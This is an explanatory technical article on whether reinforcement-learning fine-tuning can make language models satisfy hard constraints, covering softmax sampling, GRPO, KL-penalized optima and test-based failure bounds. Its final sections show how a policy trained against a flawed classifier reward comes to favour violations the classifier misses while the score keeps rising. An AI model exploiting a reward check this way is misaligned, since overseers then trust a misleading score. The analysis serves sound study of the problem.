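# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models and whether it enforces hard constraints on text

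## What is reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and what counts as a hard constraint?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It used to be a small final step. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) but more than 1.7 times as many for Beam (October 2026), according to figures collected in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026).

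Developers use reinforcement-learning fine-tuning to improve models' mathematics, code and conversational manner, and to make them obey explicit instructions about form, such as staying under 100 words, answering in valid JSON or never naming a competitor. Such a requirement is a hard constraint if every output must meet it. Whether the training can make every output comply depends on how a model produces text and on what the training maximizes.

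### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 in a three-token vocabulary give probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end.

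The probability of a complete output y for a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. Two runs of the same prompt can produce different texts, one within a length limit and one over it, so a natural measure of compliance is the satisfaction rate, the share of sampled outputs that meet the constraint. A softmax over finite scores gives every token a probability above zero, including tokens that would break a constraint, so changing those scores to other finite values cannot guarantee that the constraint is met.

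### The training loop and its objective

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that in the standard setup, one prompt and one output make up a complete episode, and the whole output receives a single reward. In each training round, the policy (the model being trained) writes one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch, a scorer rates them, and the optimizer slightly adjusts the model's weights. The updated policy then writes new outputs for the next round.

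The scorer can be a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons between outputs. It can also be a verifier, a program that checks an output against an explicit rule and returns pass or fail. Training against a verifier, or against another automatic check of correctness, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A penalty is a negative reward.

For each sampled output, the optimizer computes the direction of change in the weights that would make that output more likely. It then multiplies this direction by the advantage, a number that measures how much better or worse than average the output scored. Lambert explains that a positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

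This calculation includes only outputs that the policy wrote. In *VERIF*, a study of reward training for instruction following, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested two models on instructions that code can check. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts was more than 20% higher than the chance of success in one. They saw this as encouraging, because the models could already produce good outputs and training could make them more frequent. For hard constraints, however, a violation so rare that it never appears in the training samples receives no penalty of its own, and can become less likely only as a side effect of other updates.

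Maximizing reward alone invites trouble, since an empty reply satisfies any ban on a word. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the base model, the model as it stood before reward training. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the base model, training looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the expected reward is the average over prompts and over the outputs that π writes for them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. To estimate it, the trainer samples outputs from the policy and averages the difference log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). An output that the policy writes twice as often as the base model would contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The weight β sets the price: a large β holds the policy close to the base model, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

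Many current recipes set β to zero. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, train with no KL penalty. In his group's work on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version omitted it. Developers drop the penalty partly because automatic checks are harder to exploit than learned reward models, although a model can still exploit a narrow check.

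If the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected reward is the satisfaction rate. This is an average over outputs, and the objective has no separate term for the worst one. Raising the rate from 99.9% to 100% adds exactly as much expected reward as raising it from 50.0% to 50.1%, and if β is above zero, the added divergence penalty for reaching 100% may exceed that gain.

### PPO and GRPO

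Two algorithms dominate the literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward to expect at each token, uses the prediction as the baseline for the advantage, and removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value on any one batch. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the additional network. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

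advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model produces a group of four outputs for the prompt "Describe a beach without using the word sand". Output A avoids the word and earns a reward of 1, while B, C and D contain it and earn 0, so the group mean is 0.25. The standard deviation depends on whether we divide the sum of squared deviations by four or by three. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of rewards. The last column of the table shows Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

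| Output | Reward | GRPO, dividing by 4 | GRPO, dividing by 3 | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no "sand") | 1 | +1.73 | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| B, C, D (each) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The update makes A more likely and the other three less likely. It applies the same number to every token of an output, so in output B it penalizes the word "sand" and the surrounding description of the waves equally, even though the description wasn't the problem. The difference between them emerges only over many groups.

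When all four outputs pass, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal about the constraint. At a satisfaction rate of 99%, all outputs in a group of four pass about 96% of the time. Larger groups are more likely to include a failure. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and at the same satisfaction rate, roughly half of the groups of that size would contain at least one. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies a lone failure, which among 64 outputs would receive an advantage of about −7.9. Even so, the signal becomes rarer as the satisfaction rate approaches the 100% that a hard constraint requires.

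### Hard and soft constraints

Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, define a constraint as a testable statement about the output and use "condition" for statements about the input. In a translation task, for example, the source text is a condition, and the requirement to use a client's approved terminology is a constraint. They distinguish hard constraints, which rule out any text that fails a yes-or-no test, from soft constraints, which only require the text to come close in meaning.

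Peng and colleagues instead call a constraint hard if simple rules or code can check it, as with length, format and keywords, and soft if checking it requires understanding meaning, as with style. The two definitions usually agree, but "the reply contains no insult" is a yes-or-no requirement that no short program can check. It is best treated as soft, because any reward for it has to come from the judgment of a human, a trained classifier or another language model, and those judgments can be wrong in ways that a word count cannot.

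Four examples of hard constraints show how differently they behave while a model writes:

- A banned word. One token at any point can break the constraint, and nothing written later repairs it.
- A required word. The model can supply it at any point, so the text fails only if it ends without the word.
- A length limit. An upper limit fails at the moment the text passes it, while a minimum can fail only at the end.
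- A JSON schema. JSON is a text format for structured data, and a schema lists the fields that a document must contain and the type of value each may hold. A missing bracket, an absent field or a number in quotation marks is enough to fail.

All four depend on an exact rule, which must specify, for example, whether "sandy" counts as "sand" and whether a hyphenated compound is one word or two. A policy trained on the verifier will follow the verifier's rule, even if the person who wrote the instruction meant something else. Text that passes the check can also be false. For example, a document can match its schema perfectly and contain an invented date of birth.

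### Constraints on the whole distribution

Some requirements apply to a model's output as a whole. For example, a single biography cannot meet or violate a requirement that half of the biographies a model writes be about women. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use one notation for these distributional constraints and for per-output constraints, which they call pointwise. A feature is 1 if a text has some property and 0 if it does not. A pointwise constraint requires the feature to average 1.0 over everything the model writes, so every text must have the property. A distributional constraint sets another average, such as 0.5.

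Khalifa and colleagues argue that maximizing rewards on individual outputs cannot enforce distributional constraints, such as requiring half of all biographies to be about women. If a biography of a woman gets a higher reward than a biography of a man, the best policy without a KL penalty writes only about women. If both get the same reward, the policy has no incentive to move the share toward half. They instead multiply the base model's probability for each text with the desired property by a constant and then rescale, which changes the base model no more than necessary. If the base model writes about women 20% of the time, the constant is 4, since 4 × 0.2 equals the 0.8 left for men. They estimate the constant from samples and then train a policy to imitate the reweighted distribution.

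The argument is weaker against training with a KL penalty, because a bonus of exactly the right size could in principle produce the same balance. But the right size depends on how often the base model's text is already about a woman. That varies from prompt to prompt, and a fixed reward for "about a woman" doesn't adjust for it.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A claim that a training method makes a model follow constraints "reliably" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

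Reliability most often means a high average score, such as passing 96% of the items in a benchmark. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, object that average accuracy measures only capability. They argue that a claim of reliability must define failure, state the operating conditions and provide documented evidence. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add that an average cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks, which a user can plan around, from one that fails at random at the same rate. They also keep safety violations out of their overall score, because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still look good on average.

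"Reliable" can also mean that the rate stays high on prompts and constraints unlike those in training. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a mild form of this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. Wholly new types of constraint would be a harder test. They took the 541 prompts of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, and gave each prompt a family of ten variants, with new wording, an added harmless instruction or a changed number. A model earned credit only if it passed all ten. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, scored 95.9% on the original prompts and about 78% on the stricter measure, a relative drop of 18.3%. Some of the drop occurs because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. But if failures were independent and occurred at GPT-5's original rate, it would pass only about 66% of the families, so its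 failures seem to cluster in particular families. A user still cannot know in advance whether a request belongs to one of them.

In the strictest sense, enforcing a constraint means guaranteeing that the probability of a violation is zero for every prompt. Only this sense fits the definition of a hard constraint. A service that produces a million outputs a day and satisfies the constraint in 99.9% of them still produces a thousand violations a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a violation is a clumsy sentence or a malformed payment order.

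### Why a perfect test score is not a guarantee

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 outputs and the verifier passes them all. Statisticians in medicine have long dealt with the equivalent case, a small drug trial in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the bound. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

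(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 1,000 this gives 0.299%, and the shortcut 3/n gives 0.3%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about three in a thousand. Lower rates are even easier to miss. A model with a failure rate of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

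The calculation also assumes conditions that tests of language models often do not meet. A thousand outputs drawn from twenty prompts show little about how the model will respond to other prompts. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold when the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes, and every further round of reward training changes the model. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for the harm. In a language-model test, for example, a verifier that searches for "sand" in lower case will miss "Sand" at the start of a text.

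More trials shrink the bound but never bring it to zero. A guarantee has to come from how the system produces or releases its text. For example, constrained decoding sets the probability of rule-breaking tokens to zero during generation, and a correct verifier blocks every output that fails.

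## Can training on a reward guarantee that a constraint holds?

Reward training can make violations of a hard constraint extremely rare, but it can't reduce their probability to exactly zero if the policy samples from a softmax. Even perfect training wouldn't eliminate them, because the policy that maximizes the usual objective still sometimes breaks the constraint, at a rate that can be calculated with a short formula.

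### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual objective is the expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), the charge for moving away from the base model π₀. Suppose the optimizer could choose any distribution over outputs, with no limits from the network's design or the length of training. For a given prompt, the best choice would be

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and exp(r(y)/β) is the number e raised to the power r(y)/β. Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output's new probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

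Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove this by measuring how far an arbitrary policy π lies from π\*. Substituting the formula for π\* into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π\*) = log Z − (1/β) × [expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)]

The expression in brackets is the training objective, and log Z is the same for every policy. A policy therefore scores higher exactly when it is closer to π\*, and π\* scores highest. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and π\* as the updated belief. Bayesian updating on finite evidence can lower a positive prior probability but never reduce it to zero.

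With a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0, the formula becomes very simple. Every passing output gets the factor e^(1/β), and every failing output gets the factor 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the satisfaction rate of the best policy from the base model's satisfaction rate A:

satisfaction rate = A × e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A × e^(1/β))

In other words, ideal training multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β).

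*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) reports a realistic base rate. In one experiment, Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, wrote 30-token texts without a prompt, and each text was required to contain the string "amazing". About 0.23% of the texts did, or one in 435, so the odds of passing were 0.0023 / 0.9977, or about 0.0023. At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,026, which raises the odds to about 51 to 1. The table gives the result for four values of β.

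| β | Factor on the odds of passing | Satisfaction rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.62% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 98.07% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.99991% | about 9 in ten million |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts violations by a factor of more than 20,000, but no β above zero eliminates them. At β = 0.1, the best policy has an expected reward of 0.981 and a KL penalty of 0.586. Removing its last violations would add 0.019 to the reward but at least 0.021 to the penalty. This trade-off is unfavorable at every positive β, because the penalty added by removing each further violation grows without limit as the violation rate approaches zero, while the reward gained stays fixed.

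The same β also produces very different satisfaction rates on different prompts. At β = 0.1, the best policy violates the constraint about once in 22,000 outputs on a prompt where the base model passes half the time. On a prompt where the base model passes once in a million, the best policy passes only 2.2% of the time. Dymetman recommends choosing the satisfaction rate first and calculating β from an estimate of A. For example, a 90% target requires β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes 50%. No positive β achieves a 100% target.

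A trainer might instead try a heavier penalty for violations. If the penalty is c instead of 1, the factor on the odds becomes e^(c/β), so doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving β. In GRPO without a KL penalty, the size of the violation penalty has no effect when the constraint is the only source of reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. A penalty of 1,000 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1. An infinite penalty would make the best policy fully compliant in theory, but every softmax policy would then have an expected reward of minus infinity, so the optimizer could not rank them. A trainer can also limit the average number of violations, but this still permits individual ones.

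### The gold distribution and a β of zero

As β shrinks toward zero, failing outputs lose their share of π\*, and passing outputs keep their probabilities relative to one another. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the limit is the gold distribution, which is the base model's distribution restricted to passing outputs and rescaled:

g(y) = π₀(y) / A if y passes, and 0 if it fails

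In the "amazing" example, every text with the word becomes about 435 times as likely as before, and every text without it becomes impossible. Texts that pass the check therefore keep their relative probabilities in the gold distribution. Kim and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two sentences, one stating that people first cultivated potatoes in South America and the other that they did so in Africa. If both pass the check and the true one is 100 times as likely as the false one under the base model, it is also 100 times as likely under the gold distribution.

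Among all policies that always comply, the gold distribution is the closest to the base model. To show this, Kim and colleagues take any fully compliant policy p and split its divergence from the base model into two parts:

KL(p ‖ π₀) = KL(p ‖ g) + KL(g ‖ π₀)

The first part is zero only if p is the gold distribution. The second is the same for every p and equals −log A, or about 6.07 in the "amazing" example, so perfect compliance incurs a finite penalty. The training objective reaches its optimum short of perfect compliance because the last reductions in violations would add more to the penalty than to the reward.

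Setting β to exactly zero, as many current recipes do, removes the KL penalty, so the objective is only the satisfaction rate. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every policy that writes only correct outputs maximizes this objective, and that no gradient distinguishes one such policy from another. The gold distribution scores 1, and so does a policy that writes "This is amazing." every time. The policy that training moves toward depends on the starting point, the samples drawn and the details of the optimizer.

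A small positive β favors the gold distribution in theory, but a real network may not be able to represent it. Dymetman shows the consequence with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an output passes if its first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy conditions each token only on the previous one, so it cannot compare the last token with the first. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone, although the gold distribution gives about 49% to the six passing sequences that are not repetitions.

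Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process all the earlier tokens and do not share this limit. Dymetman presents the tendency to collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. But in the same example, gradient training at small β also collapsed when the policy was flexible enough to represent the gold distribution exactly. A small β can therefore produce a high satisfaction rate without bringing the policy near the distribution given by the formula.

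### Why fine-tuning cannot remove an output

Even without the KL penalty, fine-tuning would not bring the violation rate to zero. It changes the tokens' scores but leaves them finite, so the softmax still gives every token a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so texts that violate the constraint also keep a probability above zero.

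Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can never fully eliminate any output that the base model could produce. They apply this to PPO and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Supervised training has the same limit. If a developer samples many texts, deletes those that contain the token "bad" and trains on the rest, the token becomes rarer but remains possible. They also expect this filtering to be inefficient, because the model trains on no examples of the mistake. Reward training does use such examples, as long as the policy still produces them.

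The probability left on a forbidden token can be tiny. If the token's score is 20 below that of the leading token, its probability is at most about two in a billion. But the risk recurs at every position, so a forbidden token with a probability of one in a million at each position appears in about 0.1% of 1,000-token texts.

In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding makes a token's probability exactly zero when its score is about 104 or more below the highest score. But the objective does not steer training toward such a gap, and a guarantee would require one for every prompt, at every position where the token could break the constraint.

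### Why learning stalls at both ends

Training is unlikely to get close to the theoretical optimum for a rare violation, because the information it learns from runs out. In GRPO, a group provides no signal if all its outputs pass or all fail. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of such a group. For a satisfaction rate p and G outputs per prompt, it is

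p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 outputs per prompt and a violation rate of 0.1%, the share of groups that lack a signal is 0.999¹⁶ plus a negligible second term, or about 98%. Only about one group in 63 contains a violation. Most groups also lack a signal when success is rare. At the 0.23% success rate of the "amazing" example, about 96% of groups contain no success. At a satisfaction rate of 50%, only about three groups in 100,000 lack a signal.

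A real set of prompts usually produces more groups without a signal than its average success rate predicts, because the model nearly always succeeds on some prompts and nearly always fails on others. Nie and colleagues measured this while training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average success rate predicted that 56% of groups of two would lack a signal, but 90% did. In one run with groups of four, 69% of 800 groups had no signal. The calculation depends only on how often outputs pass, so it also applies to constraints on form.

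The same stall can occur outside GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does, whether the average reward is high or low, and extends the result to PPO. For a pass/fail reward with pass probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when p is near 0 or 1.

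Progress slows as violations become rare, even in the simplest case, where the policy makes a single choice between a compliant token, with probability p, and a forbidden one. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the compliant token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a satisfaction rate of 50% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. If the optimizer follows this slope with a fixed step size, the violation rate eventually falls in proportion to one over the number of steps, so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the last. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up by a constant factor, but for a fixed group size, the violation rate still falls in proportion to one over the number of steps once violations are rare.

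When all 16 outputs in a group pass, the reward signal disappears. If β is above zero, only the KL penalty still changes the policy, moving it back toward the base model, which broke the constraint more often.

Several remedies work well when the model rarely satisfies the constraint at first. Razin and colleagues found that a short phase of supervised training helped the model learn from the reward training that followed. On some datasets, using 1% of the inputs for supervised training led to 96% of the final reward reached by using all of them. Their models, GPT-2 and T5, are now old, but the mathematics does not depend on the model's age. For an explicit constraint, a developer can also state the requirement in the prompt, so that some outputs satisfy it from the start.

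Nie and colleagues replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that every passing output has an advantage of +1 and every failing output −1. With groups of four, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.5% before training to 73.8% with the fixed reference, but only to 28.4% with the group average. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 85.8% with the fixed reference and 81.7% with the group average, as expected if missing signals had caused it.

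The fixed reference helps much less when the satisfaction rate is near 100%. A group of 16 passing texts does produce an update, but the update only makes those texts more likely and contains no example of what to avoid. The average update over many groups follows the slope of the satisfaction rate, which is also close to zero. Nie and colleagues attribute another remedy to an algorithm called DAPO, which keeps drawing groups until one contains both passes and failures. This takes about 1,000 outputs per useful group when the violation rate is 0.1%, and about a million outputs when the rate is one in a million.

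### Why a model may be unable to match the gold distribution

A simple but slow way to sample from the gold distribution is to draw texts from the base model and discard those that fail the constraint. In the "amazing" example, this takes about 435 draws for each text kept. Building a model that samples from the gold distribution directly, one token at a time, is harder.

Such a model has to take the future into account. At each step, the gold distribution adjusts the base model's probability as follows:

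g(token | text so far) = π₀(token | text so far) × S(text so far + token) / S(text so far)

S is the probability that the base model would produce a passing text if it continued from that point. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". A text that begins by saying that a proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of something is likely to use the banned word next. The gold distribution therefore makes that opening less likely. Deleting "malaria" only at the last moment satisfies the ban but leaves too many texts about mosquitoes.

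S is easy to calculate for some constraints. If the text must begin with a given phrase, the program can write the phrase and let the base model continue. If the base model is an n-gram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous few words, standard algorithms can calculate S for required and banned words. Kim and colleagues know of no exact method for the same constraints on a neural language model, though they do not prove that none exists.

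Their Theorem 1 shows that no method works in every case, provided that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in polynomial time. Standard language models compute each token in polynomial time. If P differs from NP, there is a polynomial-time language model and a polynomial-time check such that no polynomial-time language model has exactly the resulting gold distribution.

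The proof uses 3SAT, a problem in NP that is as hard as any other in that class. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets them all. For example:

- Condition 1: x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true.
- Condition 2: x₁ is false, or x₃ is false.

The assignment 1, 1, 0 (true, true, false) meets both conditions, and 0, 1, 0 fails the first. Checking an assignment is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether any given list of conditions has a valid assignment.

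Kim and colleagues take a base model that can write any list of conditions followed by any assignment. The verifier passes a text only if the assignment meets the conditions. The gold distribution therefore contains only solvable lists, each with a valid assignment.

Suppose a polynomial-time model matched this distribution exactly. We could then check whether a list is solvable by feeding it to the model as the opening of a text and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The product would be positive if the list had a solution and zero if it had none. This would solve 3SAT in polynomial time, and since every problem in NP reduces to 3SAT, P would equal NP.

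Theorem 1 depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which almost all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November, an algebraic analogue that researchers have treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. Those proofs do not settle whether P ≠ NP, so Theorem 1 remains conditional.

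The assumption that P does not equal NP isn't needed for language models as Kim and colleagues formally define them, with a softmax over real-valued scores. Such a model gives every text a positive probability, so it cannot match a gold distribution that excludes some texts. The complexity argument extends the result to a wider class of models that can set the probability of chosen tokens to exactly zero, showing that even these cannot always match the gold distribution.

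The theorem rules out an exact match in general, but not a match for a particular constraint, such as a banned word, or a close approximation for any constraint. Because it concerns how computation grows with length, it sets no numerical limit for texts of, say, 500 tokens. It also does not show that satisfying a constraint is impossible. Kim and colleagues satisfy constraints every time by training an approximation to the gold distribution and rejecting outputs that violate the constraint.

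### Compliance without the gold distribution

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy the constraint perfectly by always writing the same valid sentence. Such a model is useless for almost any purpose, so they also ask that the trained model stay close to the base model.

A less extreme program of theirs gives a similar result. It lets Gemma-2B write freely and, if "amazing" has not appeared in the first 29 tokens, forces it in as the 30th and last token. Every text therefore contains the word, but the gold distribution's divergence from this program is 6.06, almost the same as its divergence of 6.07 from the untouched base model. The divergence remains high because the program adds the word to the end of ordinary texts, whereas the gold distribution consists of texts in which it arose naturally.

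A few instructions are computationally hard to follow. For example, if a polynomial-time model could always find a valid assignment when given a solvable 3SAT problem, P would equal NP. This is a different claim from Theorem 1, and it has little bearing on constraints such as word bans and length limits, for which a compliant text is usually easy to find.

### Truncated sampling and tolerable failure rates

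The softmax argument holds only if the software samples from all tokens, and many systems do not. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%. All three give the remaining tokens a probability of exactly zero. If reward training has lowered a banned word's probability to one in a million, nucleus sampling will normally remove it.

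This is a good reply to the claim that a trained model must sometimes fail, but it does not guarantee that the constraint holds, because truncation removes tokens for being unlikely, not for breaking the rule. If "sand" is banned, a model may still give it the highest probability after "the children built a castle out of wet", and greedy decoding will then write it every time. Greedy decoding makes the violation rate on each prompt either 0% or 100%, and the developer still has to find out which prompts produce violations. Truncation can also remove a required word to which the model assigns a low probability.

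In practice, a tiny failure rate may be good enough. The best policy at β = 0.05 violates the constraint in nine of every ten million outputs, so a service that used it to generate a million outputs a day would produce about one violation a day.

However, the formula gives the rate for an ideal policy, and a developer still has to reach that rate and confirm it. In training with groups of 16, only about one group in 70,000 would contain a violation. Confirming the rate would take more than three million test outputs without a failure. Users may also send prompts that make violations more likely, deliberately or not. Even without such prompts, if the failure rate is one in a million, someone who wants a forbidden output and can send a million requests should expect about one success.

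## How do learned discriminators compare with explicit checks as the source of the penalty?

The formulas for the best policy assume that every output that breaks the constraint gets a lower reward than every output that meets it. A verifier satisfies this assumption if its code implements the rule correctly. A discriminator is a classifier trained on examples to estimate whether an output has some property. It satisfies the assumption only approximately, and training against its scores can make its mistakes more common. If a program can check a hard constraint, it is the better source of the penalty, and the few direct comparisons support this. Discriminators are useful for requirements that nobody can write as a rule.

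### How a discriminator's score becomes a reward

An early design came from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) credits SeqGAN with first extending the idea to sequences of tokens. SeqGAN's discriminator learns to distinguish real sequences from generated ones, and its score for a complete sequence becomes the generator's reward. To score an unfinished sequence, SeqGAN completes it several times at random and averages the scores. SeqGAN worked on poetry and music but suffered from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs.

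SeqGAN's reward measures how closely text resembles the training data, which is a poor substitute for checking a rule. If 3% of the human-written texts exceed a length limit, a generator that imitates them perfectly also exceeds it 3% of the time.

An attribute classifier estimates one chosen property, such as toxicity. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 using rewards from Perspective, a classifier that scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In one version, the reward for a complete text was 1 minus its toxicity score. In another, each sentence earned the text's score before the sentence was added minus its score afterward. If the score starts at 0 and is 0.05, 0.40 and 0.42 after each of three sentences, the sentences earn −0.05, −0.35 and −0.02. These add up to −0.42, the same penalty the whole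 text would receive, but most of it falls on the second sentence, which added the most toxicity.

Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity more than rewarding the whole text. Wu and colleagues drew four continuations of each test prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score across prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training on whole-text rewards and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. But Perspective scored the text in both training and testing, so the experiment can't show whether the policy also learned to write toxic text that Perspective misses.

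A preference reward model learns from human choices between two outputs. It assigns each output a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, for example, there is an 88% chance that people prefer A. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and no score marks the boundary between passing and failing. Compliance is also only one influence on people's choices. People may prefer a helpful answer of 110 words to a dull one of 95, even if the prompt set a limit of 100.

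### How much a small classifier error matters

Suppose that 10% of a base model's outputs violate a constraint and that a classifier passes 2% of the violations and 95% of the compliant outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 1,000 violate the constraint and 20 of those pass. Of the 9,000 compliant outputs, 8,550 pass. If a developer uses the classifier as a filter, the share of released outputs that still violate the constraint is

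20 / (20 + 8,550) = 0.23%

or about one in 430. The filter also discards 450 compliant outputs, nearly a third of everything it rejects.

When a developer uses the same classifier's pass or fail as a training reward, the best policy's violation rate cannot fall below 0.23%. As β shrinks, that policy approaches a gold distribution in which the classifier decides what passes, and 0.23% of that distribution violates the constraint. If β is exactly zero, this limit no longer applies, because a policy that writes only undetected violations also earns a perfect score.

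The outcome can be worse if the reward is the classifier's numerical score. Suppose all rejected outputs score 0, compliant outputs that pass score 0.8, and undetected violations score 1.0 because they contain features that the classifier associates with good text. The table shows what the formula for the best policy gives for these scores.

| β | Average classifier score | Outputs that violate the constraint |
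|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.686 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.745 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.799 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.803 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.823 | 11.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.996 | 98.1% |

Light optimization reduces violations because it removes the many outputs that the classifier correctly rejects. Stronger optimization then favors the few violations that the classifier overrates, and at β = 0.02 almost every output is a violation. The classifier's average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady improvement.

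This result depends on the scores, which are invented for the example. If the undetected violations scored below the compliant outputs, stronger optimization would make them rarer. But a language model can write an enormous number of texts, and a violation that the classifier overrates can become common even if it starts out extremely rare. The 2% error rate describes the base model's outputs and is weak evidence of how well the classifier will do on the policy's outputs after training. Developers can label new outputs and retrain the classifier, but the policy then trains against a classifier that still has errors.

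### Measured over-optimization

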